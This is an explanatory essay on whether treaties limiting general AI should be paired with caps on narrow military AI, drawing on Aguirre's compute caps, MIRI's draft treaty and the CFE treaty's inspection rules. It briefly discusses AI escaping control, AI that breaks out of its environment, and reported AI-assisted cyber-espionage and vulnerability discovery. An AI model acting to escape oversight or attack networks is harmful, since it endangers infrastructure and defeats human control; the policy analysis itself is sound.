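# Limits on narrow military AI as a complement to treaties restricting general AI

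## What would a ban on general AI leave armed forces free to build?

Limits on narrow military AI are treaty rules, almost all still hypothetical, that would restrict AI built for one military function, such as recognising targets or finding flaws in software. They would supplement a better-known kind of proposal, the generality limit, which would stop the development of AI that can do many kinds of task at a high level, especially when it acts on its own. Several researchers have drafted agreements of this kind. Advocates of generality limits mostly want to prevent machines that could escape human control, and they deliberately leave room for specialised systems, which they expect to be useful in medicine, transport and science. But a program that detects tumours is technically similar to one that detects tanks, so a rule that permits the first because it is specialised will tend to permit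 the second too. Twentieth-century treaties capped tanks, bombers, warships and nuclear tests. Whether a treaty could cap military AI in a similar way depends on what it would measure, how inspectors could check compliance and how fast a state could undo the limits.

### Training, inference and FLOP

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions, whereas an AI system learns a task from data. Almost all modern AI uses neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers ("weights") that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve a score that measures how good the network's outputs are. Developers usually train the network on a large body of data first (pre-training), then adapt it in a shorter stage (post-training). Running the finished network is called inference.

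The computation used in training and inference is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training is measured by total FLOP, and a computer's speed by FLOP per second. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimates in *Keep the Future Human* that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that running a model of that kind at the speed of human reading and writing takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

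Aguirre calls an AI system narrow if developers train it for one task or a small family of tasks and must retrain it for anything else. Chess programs and image recognisers are narrow, and so is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT handles many tasks, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones in use.

Narrow systems can still be very strong. Aguirre thinks developers could probably devise a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that people do, and then train a narrow system to beat people at it. Many military tasks already have a score, such as whether a recognition system found the tank or whether code broke into the server.

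### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He classifies self-driving cars as strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality and AlphaFold in intelligence. Under his proposal, regulation would tighten as a system combined more of these strengths. Developers could freely train a system that is strong in only one. They would have to register a system strong in two with a national authority before training it, then submit independent audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level) before releasing it. A system strong in all three would need approval before training began.

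Aguirre backs these tiers with two hard caps. The first would limit the computation used to produce any model to 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times the figure for GPT-4 and more than any developer had used when he wrote. The second would limit the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 model needed about that speed to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as a competent person. He would enforce both caps through the few companies that make AI chips, using locks in the hardware, and eventually through an agreement that included the United States and China.

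Aguirre's proposed rules would do little to restrict narrow weapons. A drone that flies itself and recognises vehicles as well as a trained analyst is strong in autonomy and intelligence but weak in generality. Its makers would have to register it and file a safety case with an authority belonging to the government that ordered the drone. Aguirre would move some narrow systems, such as an expert in virology, into a higher tier because of the harm they could do, but he gives no military example. He asks that AI in weaponry and command systems be trustworthy and secure, which he thinks current AI is not, but this requirement would not limit how many such systems armed forces build or how powerful they are.

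The caps might even speed up narrow military work. Aguirre expects companies that can no longer build ever-larger models to put their resources into smaller, more specialised ones. He also suggests that a developer with a fixed computing budget might spend half on general training and half on a few specialities, producing a model with superhuman skill in those specialities and near-human general ability. He means this to reassure the industry, but arms makers could hire the same engineers to build narrow military systems.

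### The MIRI draft

A much stricter scheme came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty of fifteen articles. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, the treaty restricts development that could lead to it. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, in which each has a veto, to oversee a technical body that does the daily work.

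| What the rule covers | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including further training of models older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training that falls under neither ban | Above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
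| Chips in one place or networked together | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues' ban starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, a level some 2025 models had already passed. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the threshold low because improved methods reduce the computation needed. By the estimate they cite, the FLOP required to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research into better training methods for general systems and into more efficient AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

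Safe narrow applications get exemptions. The technical body could authorise training runs, even above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director deems safe, unless the United States or China objected. Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged", and the text's examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks".

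### What the draft contains on military AI

No article of the draft limits military AI. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological weapons and the undermining of nuclear deterrence among the dangers of advanced AI. They judge that humanity could probably survive these, and they wrote the agreement to address the danger they think it could not survive. A parallel version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has the same training thresholds and lets a council of fifteen states grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote. Its articles on training, chips and monitoring don't limit military AI either.

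Three passages bear indirectly on what armed forces could build. Article VII allows less intrusive monitoring of data centres that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary indicates that this provision is meant for militaries and intelligence agencies, but the monitoring would be used only to detect work towards superintelligence. Article XII, by contrast, authorises states to use cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone building superintelligence. A state that took this duty seriously would have a reason to keep its cyber weapons effective.

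The nearest thing to a real limit is in an appendix on how negotiations might unfold. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a "No First Use" pledge on AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Scher and colleagues label this sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also lists a commitment of this kind as the first step toward adoption. Neither text explains how anyone would check compliance.

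The draft would still restrict military AI indirectly. Suppose an air force wanted to train a large model on radar and satellite data, using 10^23 FLOP. It would have to report the run, give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect such runs to involve classified data, so they provide for logged access and a ban on carrying storage devices out. Even so, the American and Chinese militaries seem unlikely to accept these terms for a targeting system. In practice, 10^22 FLOP could become the ceiling for new military models, because militaries would want to keep foreign inspectors away from their training runs.

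More oddly, the definition of a chip cluster could cover a drone depot. A cluster is any set of AI chips, in one place or networked to work together, with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A depot holding more than 1,600 drones, each with an AI processor one-hundredth as fast as an H100, would meet that definition and have to be declared and monitored like a data centre. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this case and probably did not intend it. Negotiators of a real treaty would have to decide whether such depots count.

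### Three existing systems under the two schemes

Narrow systems can outperform humans with little training compute. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, which works out at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A target recogniser trained with the same amount would use one-fiftieth of the compute at which the MIRI draft requires even a report, and one five-millionth of Aguirre's cap. Under these thresholds, an army could train any number of such recognisers and fit them to any weapon.

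Both texts give self-driving vehicles as an example of acceptable narrow AI. Neither distinguishes a self-driving taxi from a self-driving armed vehicle, although under the MIRI draft either great power could veto an exemption for a large training run. The word "narrow" can also be imprecise. Aguirre remarks that driving is nominally a narrow task but that doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world, and the same must be true for a machine that has to tell soldiers from farmers.

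The third system is a general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Their draft would ban training an equivalent model from scratch but let people keep running this one, because they see no feasible way to stop the use of models that are already public. An armed force could use it to sort intercepted messages or search code for weaknesses. It could also train the model further on military data with up to 10^23 FLOP, 2% of the original training compute, and would need no permission for the first 10^22 FLOP.

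What armies would keep depends a good deal on the date of a treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their threshold in mid-2025, and developers have added more since. They acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause catastrophe simply by running, governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures than their draft contains.

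### Present policy and the four kinds of cap

Neither scheme is in force, and official policy in late 2026 stops short of a ban on general AI. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding law and covers general-purpose models, but as Aguirre points out, it exempts military AI and does not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Much of the rest consists of voluntary commitments and calls to pace development. Scher and colleagues conceded from the start that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and MIRI does not expect states to adopt it in a single step. Any limit on narrow military AI would therefore complement a treaty that is still only a proposal, so negotiators could design the two together.

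A domain cap is a limit on AI in one named military field, and it can take four forms. An inventory cap limits how many items of one kind a state may hold, such as drones that choose their own targets. A performance cap limits what a system can do, such as its range, its speed or its score on an agreed test. An input cap limits what goes into making a system, such as computing power or training data. A use limit restricts what a state may use a system for, whatever the system can do.

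The training thresholds proposed by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues work as input caps, but they apply to AI in general rather than to any military field. Aguirre's limit on how fast AI systems may run is closer to a performance cap. The pledge on cyberattacks is a use limit and the only rule in either scheme that restricts a particular military use of AI.

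## Who has proposed limits on narrow military AI, and why add them to a general ban?

The researchers who draft generality limits and the researchers who study arms control for military AI have mostly worked apart. No published text appears to make a full case for joining the two kinds of limit, though both groups have supplied parts of one. Put together, the argument for pairing has three steps:

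1. A ban on general AI leaves the narrow route open. A state can obey the ban to the letter and still gain a military lead with specialised systems that find targets or break into networks.
2. A state that fears a rival's lead in such systems will refuse to sign the ban, or will leave it later and use general AI to catch up.
3. A cap on the most dangerous narrow systems reduces this fear, so more states sign the ban and stay in it.

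People who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds have a reason to limit them whatever happens to general AI. If the pairing argument holds, even someone who worries only about superintelligence has a reason to limit them.

### How much of the design exists in print

Aguirre comes closest to proposing a domain cap in a footnote that puts an expert virology system in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". He thus accepts that a narrow system's field alone can make it dangerous enough to restrict. An AI that tracks missile submarines would seem to belong in a higher tier for the same reason. But a higher tier only requires a developer to satisfy its own government, whereas a cap would be a binding commitment between rival states.

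Aguirre's section on national security recommends an American "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI instead of a cap on weapons. The project would build security features into AI chips, develop ways to prove mathematically that a system has a working off-switch, and use AI to rewrite existing software in provably secure form. Secure software would make cyber weapons less effective without any treaty limiting them, so the project is partly a substitute for a cap.

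He also endorses *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own plan. According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), the plan's conditions include a limit on general intelligence and a ban on AIs that can break out of their environment. Read strictly, the second condition would cover many AI hacking tools, since software that can escape from one protected computer can probably break into another, but it would not cover a system that recognises tanks.

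The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in 2025 during a session of the UN General Assembly, covers military and civilian dangers together. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, among them 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They ask governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, and in early December no such agreement is in sight. Three of the organisers' examples bear on armed forces:

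- no AI authority over nuclear launches;
- no weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- no uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

An army could respect all three and still own any number of drones of any quality, as long as people controlled the killing. The campaign does not endorse any specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

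A similar list from the World Economic Forum (2025) would prohibit AI that copies itself, breaks into computers or physically attacks people. However, it covers only "unauthorized" break-ins and may exempt attacks in "explicitly authorized contexts", so a government could presumably authorise its own army to do either.

The fullest treatment from the arms-control side is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* by Scharre and Lamberth (2022), two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present and concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states could limit particular uses. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) complain that their colleagues often study superintelligence when military AI is the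 more immediate problem. They want research on arms control to start now but suspect it is too early for actual limits. Neither paper links limits on military AI to a general ban. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are a separate process, in which the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for bans and restrictions in August 2026 (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

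The literature therefore contains complete draft treaties against general AI, lists of military uses to prohibit, and criteria for judging which limits might work. It does not appear to contain any proposal that combines a limit on generality with a cap on the inventory, performance or inputs of narrow military AI. Anyone who wants such a cap has to derive it from older treaties.

### How far the narrow route leads

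The proposed bans clearly leave specialised weapons legal, though it is less clear that such weapons could give one state a dangerous lead. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will overturn the balance between nuclear powers, but he identifies two applications that could matter in conventional war.

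AI could make military targeting faster, more accurate and larger in scale. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI could also aid cyber penetration. Fearon thinks a state that could fix its own security flaws while disabling an enemy's command networks would gain a great deal, at least in the short run.

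Targeting is well suited to narrow AI. Fearon lists image recognition among the well-defined problems that machine learning already handles, and recognising a vehicle takes no knowledge of law or chemistry.

On cyber-attack, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites two disclosures by the AI company Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and had penetrated roughly four of them. In April 2026 it announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old.

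Both cases involved general-purpose models. A strict limit on generality would block successors to these models, even if it left existing ones in use. It is unclear whether a purpose-built narrow system could match them. The first step of the pairing argument is therefore stronger for AI that finds targets than for AI that attacks networks.

### Would fear of a narrow lead keep states out?

Aguirre argues that fear of a rival's "decisive strategic advantage" drives the race to general AI. A narrow system could provoke the same fear. States have made their restraint depend on what others do. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a shorter version of their study, that Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 protocol against poison gas only after declaring that it would no longer bind them if any country broke it. Developments in one field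 can also weaken restraint in another. Fearon notes that American missile defence, and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting it, seem to have contributed to Russia's decision to build new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

But states also accept limits in one field while competing hard in another. The Cold War superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of orbit but went on building missiles. The freedom to build narrow systems may also be why armed forces would accept a general ban. Aguirre appeals to this interest when he tells national security officials that controllable AI tools would be a source of "defense as well as national power". Limits on narrow military AI would take away some of what armed forces would get in return for accepting the ban.

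Fearon's main argument goes further and suggests that nuclear powers have little to fear. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An attacker could remove that protection only with a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence against retaliation.

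A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. An enemy could get round even a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the country or sending them by sea.

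Fearon applies this argument to everything from present machine learning to superintelligence. If superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, a narrow system could not either. The United States and China could then tolerate each other's narrow systems and sign a ban on general AI without capping them. The same reasoning makes the ban easier to accept, since a nuclear power that gave up general AI would not be risking its survival.

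This objection to pairing is serious but incomplete. Nuclear deterrence protects only states that have nuclear weapons, and only where their vital interests are at stake. A government in Taipei or Warsaw, for example, has no nuclear weapons of its own. Fearon also concedes that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a time, and that the arms racing needed to restore them would be dangerous too.

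In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers expect it to do. He is writing about attacks on a rival's AI projects, but the point also applies to treaties. A government that overrates its rival's submarine-tracking AI may refuse to sign a ban even though its own submarines are safe.

Fearon's argument does leave fewer caps worth having. Between the United States and China, a limit on ordinary battlefield drones would do little to protect a general ban. It would be better to cap systems that seem to threaten nuclear forces, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by penetrating nuclear command networks, but these systems are hard to observe from outside.

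### Would a cap reduce the fear?

Scharre and Lamberth think arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability is a weapon's perceived military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and disruption of the political order. Feasibility depends on four conditions: the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice, they can check whether others are obeying it, and only a few states must consent for it to work. The table compares narrow military AI with their criteria and historical examples.

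| Criterion | Historical example | Narrow military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | States keep nuclear weapons but mostly renounce chemical ones, which are less useful | High for the systems that rivals fear most |
| Horribleness | States banned permanently blinding lasers | High for machines that choose whom to kill, low for software that finds flaws |
| Clarity | A pre-1914 rule covered gas only in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters | States have no agreed definition of AI |
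| Ability to comply | German bombers hit central London by mistake in 1940, and restraint over cities collapsed | An autonomous weapon may break a rule that its owner meant to keep |
| Verification | The superpowers used their own intelligence to check the SALT I treaty | Software is invisible from outside and easy to change |
| Number of states | Many Cold War treaties needed only two powers | Few for the largest models, many for drones |

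The first row shows the main difficulty in pairing limits on narrow military AI with a general ban. Scharre and Lamberth report that two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, separately reviewed the history of weapons regulation and agreed that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. States rarely give up effective weapons, but a cap reassures a rival only if it covers them, so the caps that would most help a general ban are also the hardest to obtain.

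Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states can never ban a weapon with military value. A cap also requires states to give up less than a ban does. The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships they valued highly, largely to avoid a costly arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited nuclear missiles while keeping thousands of warheads.

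A cap that nobody can check might do harm. Lamberth and Scharre point out that if the forbidden capability lies in the software, a state can install an update after the inspectors leave. Continuous software monitoring would catch the change, but it could also cause alarm over a harmless update just before a conflict. They suggest limiting features that outsiders can observe. For example, states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones regardless of their software, though armies would then lose the simple ones as well.

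The monitoring that comes with a general ban would not help much with narrow systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a 2026 scheme for slowing AI research. Under this plan, American auditors would know that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites they could inspect, and Chinese auditors would have similar knowledge of American chips. That might be enough to detect the training of a huge general model. But at the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, a single H100 chip could train a narrow system that needed as little computation as AlphaFold in two or three days, so the remaining 1.5% of chips would be more than enough.

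Targeting caps could also make a small state with a large neighbour feel less safe. Fearon guesses that better targeting favours defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground.

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI treaties altogether. They write that Beijing "intends to cheat" on any AI agreement, while American law would hold the United States to it. They compare the expected cheating to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet record on arms control. They also think that treaties that count and cap weapons cannot work for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would see no difference. They want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing instead, and they cite estimates that control over these could last five to ten years.

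They infer China's intentions from its conduct under trade agreements and offer no direct evidence about AI. If they are right, their argument also rules out the generality limit, so it gives no reason to prefer a ban without caps. Their own policy is also evaded. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

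Their point about counting is better, though it applies more to software than to hardware, since an inspector can count armed drones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Fearon, draw a different lesson from the same difficulty. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable.

### Would caps sink the main treaty?

Even a workable cap could be a mistake if it made the general ban lose its support. The American and Chinese armed forces would have to at least tolerate the ban, and a limit on their own weapons would give them a strong reason to fight it. *Critique of The Narrow Path* already judges that plan's conditions costly and the measures needed to meet them probably unpopular, even without an inventory of drones. For someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, limits on targeting software would not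 be worth two extra years of negotiation. There is some historical support for this worry, since Lamberth and Scharre find that simple prohibitions have generally held up better in war than rules with exceptions. Complicated treaties did work between Washington and Moscow, but they involved only two parties and limited what each built in peacetime.

Negotiators could reduce the risk by putting the caps in a separate protocol, so that a general ban could enter into force without them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, puts its ban on blinding lasers in Protocol IV, which a state can decline while remaining a party to the convention. Lamberth and Scharre observe that agreements often build on earlier ones, and that the ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

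The delay would have two drawbacks. A state that stayed out of the ban because it feared a rival's narrow systems would get no reassurance until the protocol was ready. Weapons may also be easier to ban before armies rely on them, so each year of waiting could make the caps harder to agree on.

*The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the campaign group ControlAI, asks individual countries to restrict superintelligence at home first and then build towards an international agreement. Weapons caps could hardly begin with countries acting alone. A study of 48 wars between states, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, found that armies seldom show restraint unless the enemy does too.

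Limits on narrow military AI might also help countries agree on a general ban. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China favours limits on AI because it is behind in large models and the hardware to run them. If they are right, a general ban alone would disadvantage the United States more than China, and the United States would want something in return. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to missile attack, so the United States could ask for limits on the AI that guides Chinese missiles. It is unclear whether China would accept such a trade.

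## How did the treaty on conventional forces in Europe count and inspect weapons?

The most detailed attempt to cap conventional weapons by number was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Anyone designing an inventory cap for military AI would probably start from it, because its negotiators had to settle what counted as one weapon, where inspectors could look and how a state could prove it had destroyed its surplus. The text and its eight protocols fill about a hundred pages in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

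The treaty was meant to remove the means for a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive in Europe. In the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), President George H. W. Bush told the Senate that the cuts would end the overwhelming advantage in conventional arms that the Soviet Union had held for more than 40 years.

### The ceilings

The treaty limited five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Both alliances had the same limits, although they started from very different levels. The treaty also set a smaller cap on how many tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces could be in active units, and the rest had to stay in storage. No single state could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined limit. In practice this rule affected only the Soviet Union.

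The table compares these limits with the holdings that the two sides declared in November 1990. The figures for the holdings come from *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, Harahan and Kuhn's history of the American inspection agency.

| Category | Limit per alliance | Of these, in active units | Limit for one state | Warsaw Pact holdings, 1990 | NATO holdings, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
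| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

Some summaries misstate these figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, gives the ceiling for armoured combat vehicles as 36,000. Both alliances already had fewer attack helicopters than the treaty allowed, so they could still buy more.

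The treaty limited where each alliance could keep its weapons as well as how many it could have. Each alliance could keep up to 7,500 tanks in active units in the central zone, which ran from the Low Countries through Germany to Poland and Hungary. Larger zones around it had their own ceilings, and a separate limit of 4,700 tanks in active units covered the northern and southern flanks, from Norway to the Caucasus. These limits made it harder to mass an army near the border between the alliances.

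The storage rules were meant to give warning before a state took weapons out of storage. A permanent storage site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, and it could not contain a firing range or training area. A state had to give 42 days' notice before removing weapons, apart from a small allowance for maintenance. Each alliance could have no more than 550 stored tanks out of storage at once, and most had to return within 42 days of removal.

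### What counted as a tank

Negotiators defined a battle tank by features that an outsider could see or measure. It was a tracked, armoured fighting vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that could turn through 360 degrees. The weight excluded fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so two armies would reach the same figure for the same vehicle. New wheeled vehicles that met the other criteria also counted. A state could not avoid the limits by building lighter tanks, because a vehicle of six tonnes or more with a gun of that size counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle", and each alliance could have only 1,500 of those.

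The negotiators listed individual models by name as well as writing definitions, because definitions alone would have left room for argument. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) names 21 types of tank, from the Soviet T-34 of the Second World War to the American M-1. Every version of a listed type counted, however its owner had modified it. A state had to notify the others when a new type or version entered service, and within 60 days they would start updating the lists, without needing a formal amendment.

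States also exchanged black-and-white photographs of each type from the side, front and top, with a measuring gauge in the picture. Inspectors could compare these with the vehicle in front of them.

Helicopters were harder to count because some models existed in both armed and unarmed versions. The treaty defined an attack helicopter as one equipped to use guided weapons, with an integrated system for aiming and firing them. To take a multi-purpose helicopter off the count, its owner had to remove the special weapon mounts and the whole aiming system, including the wiring, and send the other states photographs of each part before and after removal. Inspectors could look into the cockpit, check the serial number and have access panels opened, but the owner could refuse to switch on any weapon component for them.

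This was as close as the treaty came to inspecting military electronics. Inspectors checked only that equipment was missing and did not have to judge what the equipment could do. A similar check on AI would be possible only if the forbidden function depended on a separate, removable part.

### The exemptions

Article III contained the main counting rule, meaning the rule that settled which objects counted against the limits. It covered every weapon in the five categories within the treaty area, with seven exceptions:

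- weapons still in manufacture, including tests that form part of manufacture;
- weapons that a state used only for research and development;
- historical collections;
- weapons out of service and awaiting disposal;
- weapons awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it;
- certain armoured vehicles and helicopters that belonged to internal security forces;
- weapons crossing the area for no more than seven days.

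States could have used any of these exemptions to hide weapons, so the negotiators added safeguards. An exemption had to be consistent with the state's normal practice. If a state reported unusually high numbers of exempt weapons in more than two annual declarations in a row, the others could demand an explanation in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee. A state could have at most 250 weapons awaiting disposal, or 1% of its holdings if that was more. Security forces could keep 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles outside the limits, and any beyond that number counted toward them.

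### One vehicle under the rules

The Soviet MT-LB, a lightly armoured tracked vehicle, shows how the definitions, lists and exemptions worked together. It did not count while on the assembly line or if the army used it only for research. Once it entered service west of the Urals, it counted as an armoured personnel carrier, even if it never carried a soldier, and so towards the alliance's limit of 30,000 armoured combat vehicles. The army had to report which unit held it and where. If it was in a permanent storage site, it still counted towards the 30,000 limit, but not towards the limit of 27,300 in active units.

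How the treaty treated an MT-LB also depended on its version and who held it. The protocol listed a 120-millimetre mortar mounted on an MT-LB as artillery. Internal security troops could hold an ordinary MT-LB without it being counted. The treaty treated a third version, the MT-LB-AT, as a "look-alike".

A look-alike had the same chassis as a troop carrier and resembled it from outside, but it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry an infantry squad. Armies used such vehicles as command posts, radio stations and workshops. States had to report look-alikes but could own any number of them. Since nobody could tell them apart by their hulls, the photographs had to include a view of the interior, and inspectors could have the doors or hatches opened to look inside. Nuclear treaties used a related method for bombers, called functionally related observable differences (FRODs).

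To turn an MT-LB into a look-alike, mechanics removed the left-hand seats and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US government commentary in the same Federation of American Scientists archive, says this reduced the number of troops the vehicle could carry. It was an easy way to take a vehicle off the count, and a workshop could presumably have reversed it quickly. The treaty allowed it as an exception, and only during the first 40 months.

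The MT-LB was not on the list of vehicles that armies could convert to civilian use, so an army that wanted to get rid of one altogether had to destroy it by an approved method.

### Declarations and inspections

Verification began with declarations. Every year each state told all the others how many weapons of each type it held, which brigade or regiment had them and the coordinates of the base. The treaty called each such unit, depot or training establishment an "object of verification", and the number of inspections that a state had to accept depended on how many it had:

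| Period | Inspections a state had to accept, as a share of its objects | For a state with 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 200 |
| Three years of reductions | 10% a year | 100 a year |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 200 |
| Afterwards | 15% a year | 150 a year |

A simple calculation suggests that even these shares could deter cheating. If inspectors visit a random 15% of objects each year, a state that hides surplus tanks at one base has an 85% chance of avoiding a visit there in any one year and about a 50% chance over four years. Large violations were much riskier than small ones, because if a state needed ten bases to hide its surplus, inspectors would have only about a 20% chance of missing all ten in a year.

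An inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice of its team's arrival without saying which base it would inspect. The team named the base between one and 16 hours after landing. The hosts could not refuse, and normally had to get the team there within nine hours. Up to nine inspectors could then spend 48 hours at the base with binoculars, cameras, tape measures and laptops. If weapons were missing, the hosts had to say where they were. If more than 15% of the declared number were missing, the team could go to that place next.

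Hosts could protect some secrets by covering sensitive equipment and closing off "sensitive points", as long as they declared whether any limited weapons were inside and how many. They could also keep inspectors out of rooms with no door wider than two metres, and away from containers less than two metres in any direction. This hardly hindered inspectors, because a tank does not fit through a two-metre door.

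A state could also hide weapons away from its declared bases, so the treaty allowed challenge inspections, made at short notice, of places the state had not declared. An inspection team could name any area of up to 65 square kilometres. In the long run, a state had to accept challenge inspections numbering up to 23% of its ordinary ones, or about 34 a year for a state with 1,000 objects. Each challenge inspection also reduced the number of ordinary inspections by one.

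But a host had two hours to accept or refuse a challenge inspection. If it refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. A refused inspection did not count against the quota, so the team could pick another place. The refusal would also have shown other governments where to point their satellites. The treaty barred states from interfering with satellite monitoring or hiding weapons from it, except for normal camouflage in training and operations.

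### Destroying the surplus

States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to get down to their limits. They had to complete 25% of the cuts by month 16 and 60% by month 28. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), also in the Federation of American Scientists archive, gave armies four ways to destroy a tank:

- **Cutting:** workers sliced off parts of the hull and turret and cut the gun barrel within ten centimetres of the breech.
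- **Explosives:** charges in the gun, hull and turret went off together.
- **Crushing:** the hull and turret had to lose at least 20% of their width.
- **Smashing:** a heavy steel ball fell on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in one.

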